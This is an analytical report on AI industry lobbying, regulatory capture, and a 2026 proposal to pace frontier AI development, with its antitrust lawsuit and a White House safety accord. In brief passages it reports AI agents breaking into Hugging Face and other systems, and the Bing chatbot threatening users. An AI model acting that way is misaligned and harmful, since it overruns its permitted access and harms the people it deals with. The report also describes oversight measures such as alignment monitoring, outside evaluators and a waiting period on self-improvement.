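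| Chip exports | Keep advanced chips from China and sell to allies (2025) | Tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment | Controls that burden American cloud companies less (2025) | Not among its main requests |
| Distillation | Treat it as a security threat | Treat it as a security threat | Not among its main requests | Not among its main requests |
| Open-weight models | Consider banning some Chinese models (2025) | Same tests as for closed models | Releases some open models itself | Long opposed restrictions, more cautious since 2025 |
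| Copyright | Protect training as fair use (2025) | Defends training as fair use in court (2025) | An exception for training (2025) | Defends training as fair use in court (2025) |
| Data centres | Tax credits and more power, but no guarantees for its own sites (2025) | Faster permits (2025); will absorb power-price increases | Faster permits and more power lines (2025) | Accepted state tax breaks for its Louisiana site (2025) |

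## How the companies exert political influence, and the debate over regulatory capture

A government may grant a company's request because the request is sensible, or because the company has more influence than anyone who objects. Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. In AI policy, people who want strict rules and people who want none accuse each other of contributing to it.

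### How an industry captures its regulator

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in 1971, arguing that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit." Dickinson (2026) quotes this line in *Law Proofing the Future* to argue against new laws for AI. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had in effect protected existing airlines from competitors by not allowing any new airline onto America's main routes since 1938.

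Industries tend to win such arguments because they have more at stake than anyone else. Suppose a rule makes 130 million households pay a total of $1 billion a year in higher prices, and five companies share the money equally. Each company gains $200 million a year, so it could sensibly spend tens of millions on lobbying to keep the rule. Hardly anyone will write to Congress to oppose it, because each household loses less than $8 a year. The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why large groups with small individual stakes seldom organise.

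Regulators also depend on the industry for knowledge. An official who wants to know how a model behaved in testing usually has to ask the company that built it. Over time, officials may come to share the assumptions of the people they consult, or hope to work for them. Sometimes the relationship is corrupt. *Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the US offshore drilling regulator, which accepted gifts and some illegal payments from oil companies and rubber-stamped inspection reports. The government abolished the agency after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion killed eleven workers.

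Stigler was mainly concerned with rules that protect established companies, but later researchers extended the theory to rules that are too weak. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call a policy capture only if it harms the public interest and industry influence brought it about. Successful lobbying for a good law therefore doesn't count. This definition is sensible, but it makes capture hard to prove, because people have to agree on what the public interest is. The experts Wei and colleagues asked gave 14 different goals for AI regulation.

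### Why a large company might want a costly law

In a hypothetical market, one large company has revenue of $10 billion and ten small ones have $50 million each. All of them keep 20% of revenue as profit. A new law requires audits that cost each company $12 million a year, regardless of its size. Each small company would lose $2 million a year, so all ten close. If the large company picks up half of their sales, it earns another $50 million a year in profit, over four times the cost of its own audits.

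| | No law | Audits for every company | Audits only above $500m of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company's yearly profit | $2,000m | $2,038m | $1,988m |
| Each small company's yearly profit | $10m | Closes | $10m |

The large company could therefore support a strict law for selfish reasons, and its speeches about safety might sound just like those of a sincere company. A revenue threshold reverses the incentive by exempting the small companies. The large company then pays $12 million and gains no customers, so it has a selfish reason to oppose the law.

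A compute threshold also exempts most start-ups at first, because few can afford the $220 million training run that would bring them under the FRONTIER Act. But Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller firms. If computing per dollar keeps improving by 30% a year, the same run will cost about $59 million in five years. Ball would rather regulate the companies at the frontier than individual models. A revenue threshold wouldn't cover smaller firms as chips got cheaper, but it would miss a well-funded start-up with no sales yet.

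Experts told Wei and colleagues that industry had lobbied to raise the compute thresholds in Europe's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced.

### What policy experts see

Wei and colleagues conducted their 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and others in January and February 2024. They didn't approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The table shows how many interviews identified each main channel, as well as donations, as important.

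| Channel | Interviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would hand the AI race to China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for university laboratories |
| Information management | 9 | Publicising good uses of AI while withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to famous executives and engineers |
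| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Money for candidates, or flattering invitations to speak |

Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about rules that would shut out competitors, and only three discussed the latter. One of the three said developers were not yet trying to use regulation against competitors because they had not turned their products into a successful business. That reason no longer holds, since Anthropic alone now takes in $17 billion a quarter. Another said the idea of regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply" when a training run costs a billion dollars. This is still a good argument about the frontier, where a $12 million audit would not deter a company that can afford the chips, but it is weaker for companies that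 build smaller models.

The counts show how many experts thought a channel mattered, not how often it changed a law. Agenda-setting probably ranked highest partly because it covers so much, from talk about China to a company's choice of which risks to discuss. The interviewees were not a random sample, and people who work on the same bills in the same city may have picked up opinions from one another.

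*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study with different weaknesses. It lists 27 mechanisms of capture and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common argument in the articles for going easy on companies was that regulation stifles innovation. But lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection and in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles found by systematic search. Some of that gap must come from how they chose the articles. Coding the articles was also difficult. Two people labelled each one separately, and in 35 cases they had no mechanism in common until they discussed it. The list also includes hype and complaints about unfair rules, which can occur without influencing any regulator. Birhane and colleagues don't claim to measure how much capture occurs, and their study is more useful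 as a catalogue of tactics.

### Who brings evidence to regulators

American agencies generally have to invite public comments before they issue a binding rule, and must consider the comments they receive. Few other channels of influence leave a complete written record. If companies were using their technical knowledge to overwhelm officials, their comments would be a natural place to look for evidence of it.

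Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI issued by ten federal agencies. Removing very short comments, duplicates, and files such as spreadsheets and appended reports left 2,664. The researchers used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. They sorted these into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, and compared kinds of commenter after adjusting for the length of their comments.

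Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. In comments of the same length, government bodies, civil society groups, trade associations and universities cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour, in which companies describe their experience and their associations make the legal case.

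They also expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, as an earlier study of the food industry had found. Instead, about 55% of self-citations came from just 38 commenters: 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

These results count against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with research, but citations measure only one kind of information. A developer that described its own unpublished safety tests would give officials knowledge they lack without citing anything. The business category also covers every sort of company, so the results are weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic in particular. Tran and colleagues could not measure whether the comments changed any rule. They cite a study of 854 federal rules which found that, in about two thirds of cases where an agency referred to a comment, it made no related change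 to the binding text. A company that can get a private meeting also may not put much effort into its public comment.

### Lobbying in Washington

Federal law requires companies to disclose what they spend on lobbying. OpenAI reported $260,000 for 2023, $1.76 million for 2024 and about $3 million for 2025. Anthropic reported $280,000, $720,000 and about $3.1 million for the same years. Meta reported about $26 million for 2025, although it lobbies on many subjects besides AI.

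These sums are tiny compared with the companies' other costs. Anthropic spent about 0.07% of its 2025 revenue on lobbying, and a single favourable decision on chip exports or copyright could be worth many times that amount. The disclosures mostly leave out advertising, grants to think tanks and the time of executives who lobby only occasionally. A phone call from Altman to a senator might influence policy more than a year's work by a hired firm, and it may not appear in the figures.

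Other groups have much less to spend on lobbying than the companies do. Wei and colleagues cite a count by the campaign group Public Citizen, which found that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023 and that industry had hired 85% of them. In Brussels, industry accounted for 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings about AI that year. The companies want different things, so their lobbyists don't all push for the same policies. But workers who might lose their jobs, or people wrongly refused a benefit because of an algorithm, rarely have a lobbyist of their own.

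### Rival money in the 2026 elections

The industry's disagreements became public when developers and their backers began to finance opposing election campaigns. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its main backers were the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, who gave personally, not on behalf of OpenAI. It favours a single national framework over a patchwork of state laws.

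Two former members of Congress founded Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. Meta put $65 million into separate groups for state elections.

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress. It announced this in November 2025, seven months before the primary. The announcement may have mattered as much as the advertisements, because it could deter legislators in other states from supporting AI regulation before they knew whether Bores had lost. One of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed had seen the same effect in 2023, when Andreessen Horowitz promised to oppose politicians who stood in technology's way and many elected officials took this as a threat against anyone who supported AI regulation.

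Neither side clearly won the spring primaries. In North Carolina, a group linked to Public First Action spent about $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman who won by about one percentage point. In Illinois, Leading the Future's Democratic arm backed Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. Foushee's margin was so small that the money may have decided the race, but many other factors could have too. The results are also weak evidence of what voters think of AI, because the advertisements were often about other subjects. One attacked Bores for having worked at the data company Palantir.

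Anthropic's donation is hard to explain as an attempt to prevent regulation, since the group it supports wants more regulation, but it could be an attempt to get regulation that suits Anthropic. Between the two camps, AI companies and their investors are the main funders of the debate over how to regulate AI. A candidate who disagrees with both camps, perhaps over copyright or jobs, may find no comparable funding.

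### Money for research and think tanks

So many AI researchers have ties to industry that officials struggle to find an expert who has none. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a study in which a large majority of the academic computer scientists sampled had at some point taken money from big technology companies or worked for them. Companies also own most of the chips needed for experiments on large models, so an academic who needs those chips has a reason to choose questions that interest the owner.

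A company can benefit without changing anyone's mind. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees explained that it can find researchers who already agree with it and support them with professorships, advisory posts or partnerships. The researchers remain honest and independent, but those whose opinions suit the company have more time and larger laboratories. Venture funds similarly select founders who already believe in AGI.

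The companies' influence has limits. Birhane and colleagues list the conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency among those technology companies have sponsored, yet they presented their criticism of the industry there in 2026.

Google and Microsoft have helped pay for congressional staff with technical training. One former staffer told Wei and colleagues that such expertise sometimes makes Congress less likely to adopt "the most extreme" forms of regulation, which could reflect either capture or better drafting. People also move between government and the companies. A senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI.

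Safety advocates have financial ties as well. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has funded much of the research and policy work on catastrophic AI risk. Its main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Safety advocates would want to know if a critic of regulation had a similar tie, although his investment doesn't show that the research is wrong.

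### Does talk of catastrophe help the incumbents?

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers because they could sell more illegal drink. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists. Large developers would then be the bootleggers, who let others make the moral case for rules that only large companies can afford to follow. In this account, safety advocates can help OpenAI by supporting such rules even if their warnings of extinction are sincere.

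The best evidence for the bootlegger theory is Altman's proposal for a licensing agency in May 2023, when OpenAI was ahead. But the theory requires companies to want regulation, and most large developers have fought binding safety rules. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, although it applied only to very expensive models and would have spared small competitors. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* notes that companies were friendly towards voluntary testing but resisted SB 1047 "with all their might." Anthropic fits the theory better because it now asks for mandatory tests that its rivals would also have to pay for. Even so, the tests would apply above a compute threshold and would fall most heavily on other large companies.

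Accusations of regulatory capture can also serve people who oppose regulation. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies whose accusations seem to serve their own interests, including Andreessen Horowitz. The firm has accused large developers of seeking protection from competition, but it also invests in start-ups that would be subject to AI laws, and it helped to found Leading the Future. Its argument might still be right, but it is as self-interested as the developers it criticises.

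### Safety techniques in place of law

Some critics make nearly the opposite charge, that companies use talk of safety to get less regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes how a company can use a technique that protects people either to escape an existing law or to persuade lawmakers that they don't need a new one.

The examples of companies escaping regulation mostly concern data. In 2018, Google and Mastercard used encryption to match people's online activity with their purchases in shops, without either company seeing the other's records. Google could say that no identifiable information had changed hands, while advertisers still learned which advertisements worked. In 2021, Google told European officials that methods which keep training data on users' own devices would make it impossible to prove compliance with some of the draft AI Act's rules on datasets. These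 methods may have offered a real privacy benefit, but Google was also arguing that it should not have to meet those rules.

Companies influence new laws mainly through safety evaluations, the tests on which they base their voluntary safety policies. Yew and Judge compare these policies to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land to deprive a larger fire of fuel, because voluntary tests reduce some of the demand for legally required ones. They also note that companies describe the science of evaluation as rigorous in their own safety policies but as "nascent" when legislators want to write it into law. Amodei used that word in 2024 when he argued that SB 1047 should not be too prescriptive.

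Yew and Judge don't claim that the techniques protect no one or that the companies are insincere. That makes their argument fair but hard to test, because any safety measure that works will make a law seem less urgent. It is more revealing to look at how a company responds when lawmakers want to make its voluntary practices compulsory. Anthropic supported the state laws that did this and has since asked for stricter ones. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a company might support such a law out of self-interest, because a law based on its existing practices costs it nothing extra and forces competitors to catch up.

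### Waiting for more evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that asking for better evidence can also be a way to delay regulation, and they compare opposition to AI regulation with earlier opposition to tobacco regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence." In 2024, members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models.

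More importantly, Casper and colleagues argue that companies control much of the evidence. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed it but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Officials who wait for proof may therefore be waiting for evidence that only the regulated company could provide. Casper and colleagues propose laws that would produce this evidence, and list 15 objectives for them.

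Casper and colleagues also single out a widely read article that called for "science- and evidence-based" AI policy. Five of its 17 authors, including Meta's vice-president for AI research, had ties to companies that the article did not list. The comparison with tobacco is nonetheless unfair to some people who want more evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues also quote, have long criticised the industry's claims, and it is reasonable to ask for proof before adopting a rule that would be hard to reverse. Support for compulsory incident reports and audits often distinguishes people who want evidence from those who want to delay regulation, since both measures would produce evidence. By that standard, OpenAI and Anthropic now do better than they did in 2024, and better than a group that opposes every state law.

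### Do distant dangers crowd out present ones?

Critics also complain that stories about extinction distract people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and false information. Vertesi and colleagues go further and list arguments about safety and about regulation among five "decoys" that keep critics busy while a few companies and investors gain control of the infrastructure.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the simpler complaint, that warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms, in three survey experiments published in 2025. The 10,800 participants, in the US and Britain, read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, then said how worried they were about various dangers. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried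 about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern.

This is good evidence that the public can worry about more than one AI risk at a time. It doesn't settle what happens in a legislature, where a committee that spends its limited hearing time on bioweapons can't spend the same hours on welfare algorithms, even if its members worry about both. Companies can also narrow the discussion without mentioning extinction. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that developers kept attention on generated text and images, and treated police or military uses of the same models as somebody else's problem when people asked about them.

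## Agreements to slow down: safety measure or restraint of competition

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that rival AI companies agree to improve their products more slowly, arguing that the industry needed time to make its models safe. Competition law usually forbids such agreements, so one could be both a safety measure and an illegal restraint of competition. Within a week, consumers had sued four AI companies, alleging that they had illegally agreed to hold back their products.

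### Two companies and a delay

Suppose two companies compete for a market that will bring $100 billion in profit. If both release their next models at the same time, they get $50 billion each. If one waits a few months to do more safety work and the other doesn't, the one that races gets $80 billion. Racing also adds $20 billion in expected accident costs, such as compensation for systems the company's agents break into. The table shows each company's profit after accident costs.

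| | Company B waits | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| Company A waits | $50bn each | A $20bn, B $60bn |
| Company A races | A $60bn, B $20bn | $30bn each |

Both companies do better if they wait together than if they race. But each earns $10 billion more by racing, whatever the other does. So without an agreement both race, and even with one, each could gain $10 billion by breaking it. A company that sincerely wants to slow down therefore has good reason to ask for a rule its rivals can't escape.

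Now suppose that racing causes no accidents but costs each company an extra $20 billion in research. The numbers in the table stay the same, but an agreement to wait is now a cartel, a group of competitors who agree not to compete. The two companies save $40 billion between them, and their customers wait longer for better models. The table looks the same in both cases because it includes only the companies' profits. Accidents would also harm people outside the companies, who gain if the companies wait, whereas a cartel's customers only lose. A real agreement could both prevent some accidents and save the companies some research costs.

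### Courts and the safety argument

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Agreements to slow innovation can break competition law, just as price-fixing does. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back devices that reduce pollution, and they settled the case that year. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean exhaust fumes better than the law required.

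Courts distrust companies that say competition itself is dangerous. An American engineers' society once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 and said that such arguments should be made to Congress. AI developers make a similar argument when they say that racing makes them careless. Rivals may still write safety standards together, provided they don't use them to shut competitors out, and a company may generally slow down if it decides to do so alone.

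### Telling a safety pact from a cartel

Cartels and safety pacts both need someone to detect cheating. A cartel only needs to know whether a member has released something early, while a safety pact needs independent evaluators who can tell whether a company used the extra time to make its model safer, and who will let it proceed once it has. Spending should also differ. If each company in the example cut $20 billion from capabilities research and spent $18 billion of it on security and alignment, it would save only $2 billion by waiting. If it kept the money, or if prices rose, the cartel explanation would be much more convincing.

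A cartel also wants to keep newcomers out, while a safety pact should admit any developer that meets its standards. Efforts to control companies that refuse to join are harder to interpret. A company that raced ahead outside the agreement could take most of the market, so the members of either a cartel or a sincere safety pact would want to stop it. It then matters who stops it, because companies that force out a rival by denying it chips don't have to consult anyone, whereas a legislature can hear from customers and start-ups before it sets a rule for everyone.

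### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the industry has to slow down. He became convinced of this because AI had been speeding up AI research since the summer and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. Now he thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. By "pacing" he means that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it, not that they should stop training them.

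He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like that of its employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress."
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

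The second step is the one that worries competition lawyers. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. He also wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." That phrase describes the case in the table where both companies wait, and it would fit whether the agreement was a safety measure or a restraint of competition.

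Altman and Musk both responded favourably. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law. The next day, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Some cooperation had therefore begun before Amodei made his proposal public.

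Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver covering certain conversations about safety. The Trump administration didn't grant it, preferring to let the companies police themselves.

### The consumers' lawsuit

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September, on behalf of a wider class. The plaintiffs in the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want an injunction and three times their losses.

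As Stan explains, the plaintiffs rely on executives' statements and press reports, and allege that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public." They have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. If courts accept this reasoning, companies will have less reason to ask the government whether a safety measure is legal.

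The plaintiffs allege that the companies agreed among themselves to slow down, without a law requiring it, and that this made subscriptions less valuable. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. According to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. American courts have protected joint lobbying since the 1960s, even when companies lobby for a law that would limit competition.

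That loss could be hard to prove. If 30 million subscribers each lost $2 of value a month, a year's damages would be $720 million, or $2.16 billion after tripling. But the plaintiffs would have to show how good the models would have been without an agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic both released stronger models in November and were cutting prices that autumn, which companies in a successful cartel don't usually do. The plaintiffs would also have to prove that there was an agreement, since executives can praise the same idea without promising one another anything. By early December the case was less than three months old, and large antitrust cases often take years.

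### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it asks companies to set up:

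- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, so a company that skipped its audit would not break any new rule. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop its models. The accord mentions that laws might follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start," while Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility.

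The accord probably also gives the companies little protection from lawsuits. In 1940, the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend price-fixing by pointing out that officials had known of it and tacitly approved. Standards for audits are much easier to defend than price-fixing. But if the companies used their regular meetings to agree on release dates, Trump's signature would be a weak defence.

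### From a pact to a law

In his November sequel, Amodei moved the emphasis from an agreement among companies to legislation. He set out five principles for a federal law.

| Principle | What developers would have to do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Submit models to mandatory tests by government agencies or testers they license |
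| Embedded evaluators | Give outside evaluators roughly the access employees have |
| A speed limit | Wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones |
| Pacing the frontier | Stop training or deploying models that pass certain capability thresholds if safety and security haven't kept up |

A law like this would answer much of the antitrust objection, because public officials would set the pace and every frontier developer in the country would have to follow it. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. A company that only wanted protection would also have asked for immunity from lawsuits over harm.

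The speed limit is meant to prevent AI models from building their successors with no human involvement. For 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, a developer could not use it to make future models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own as an experiment, though it can still use the new model for safety research during that time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the period could grow. The company has also begun working with embedded evaluators and delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

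### How much time the delays would buy

Researchers can keep working with the previous model during a 60-day wait, so the wait delays research by less than 60 days. If each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, 60 days of work with the old model would take 40 days with the new one, and the delay is 20 days. Over six generations of models, the delays add up to about four months.

Two more detailed calculations gave similar results. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how long the waiting periods would delay two milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence.

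| Delay to | Wait of 60 to 90 days | Wait of 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | About 2 months | About 2 weeks |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | 3.5 to 5 months | About 4 weeks |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 126 days, for a 60-day wait | 37 days |

The agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems, because both used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. Lifland, who works there, stresses that the estimates are very uncertain. They also assume that developers apply the wait throughout the period when AI research is accelerating. In the same model, Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

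Gould and Bostock point out that none of this comes close to the year or two that Amodei hoped for. The mathematician Olle Häggström was harsher. He had earlier compared the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. After reading about the 14 days, he concluded in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that 85 would have been a better figure than 50.

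Delays of a few weeks are too short to do much for safety or to save much research spending, so they would also make a poor cartel. Lifland would prefer to cap the compute that developers use for AI research, and to pause that research while the US tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. This would allow more time, but it would also limit spending directly, so a private agreement between companies to do it would look much more like a cartel than a waiting period does.

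China complicates both explanations. If American developers waited much longer than their lead over Chinese developers, customers could switch to Chinese models. That would protect customers from a cartel but undo some of the safety benefit. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. Amodei would respond to a shrinking lead with tighter controls on chip exports.

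### Who gains from a slowdown

David Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, believes that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, means what he says. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Amodei proposed slowing the race when Anthropic was winning it and about to sell shares to the public, and that he was "not worried enough to delay going public."

The payoff table can show why a leader might favour a slowdown. Suppose A is ahead and would earn $60 billion to B's $40 billion if both companies waited, while a race would let B catch up and leave each with $30 billion after costs. A would then gain $30 billion from a joint slowdown, and B only $10 billion. Karpf also notes that Amodei wants to make rivals adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already practises.

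This criticism fits the waiting period less well, because the wait would apply to models significantly more capable than existing ones. The leader would usually have to wait first, and a follower whose model only matched the leader's last one might not have to wait at all. Altman and Musk, whose companies had less AI revenue than Anthropic, also welcomed the idea of pacing. They may have done so because they cared about safety or because they saw a chance to catch up.

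The timing of the IPO is weaker evidence than Karpf suggests. On the day of the White House accord, Altman said OpenAI would delay its own IPO until it could "make confident safety decisions," but Basu reports that the company was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Postponing a share sale doesn't make a model safer, and it can leave a company with less money to survive a delay. Still, Anthropic announced its 14-day hold and its training delay eleven days after its shares began trading, so investors who paid $83 a share at the IPO did not know of either.

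Karpf's argument about embedded evaluators is stronger. Bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them, while Anthropic invited its evaluators and could ask them to leave. Karpf also wonders who will pay the evaluators. Someone who works beside Anthropic's engineers for a fifth of their pay may eventually apply for a job there. A legal requirement of the kind Amodei now supports would prevent Anthropic from removing evaluators but would not solve the problem of their pay.

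Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for a waiver "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until the federal government takes charge. OpenAI's willingness to start without a waiver supports the view that companies don't strictly need one, but the lawsuit that followed shows why a cautious lawyer would have asked anyway.

The best financial argument against the cartel theory is that Anthropic must pay for much of its contracted computing whether or not it uses it. The companies in the example gain from waiting only if they avoid spending $20 billion each. If a company has already committed that money, it ends up with $30 billion whether they wait together or race. Slower progress could also reduce the revenue growth that Anthropic needs to pay for its contracts. But while chips are scarce, Anthropic could use its spare ones to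 serve customers, and a long slowdown would let every developer sign smaller contracts in future. OpenAI, which planned to spend $856 billion on computing by 2030 and was struggling to raise money, would save about $86 billion if a slowdown cut that plan by a tenth. OpenAI may therefore have a stronger financial motive for a pact than Anthropic, which proposed it.

Anthropic's unilateral steps are also hard to explain as part of a cartel, since a company that waits alone earns the least of any in the table. But the steps are modest, and investors don't seem to have seen them as much of a sacrifice. Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement, adding roughly $130 billion to its value. Investors may have expected rivals to slow down too, or thought a more careful company was less likely to cause an expensive accident.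 Some of the rise may have been unrelated to the essay, because the shares had fallen below their IPO price the week before.
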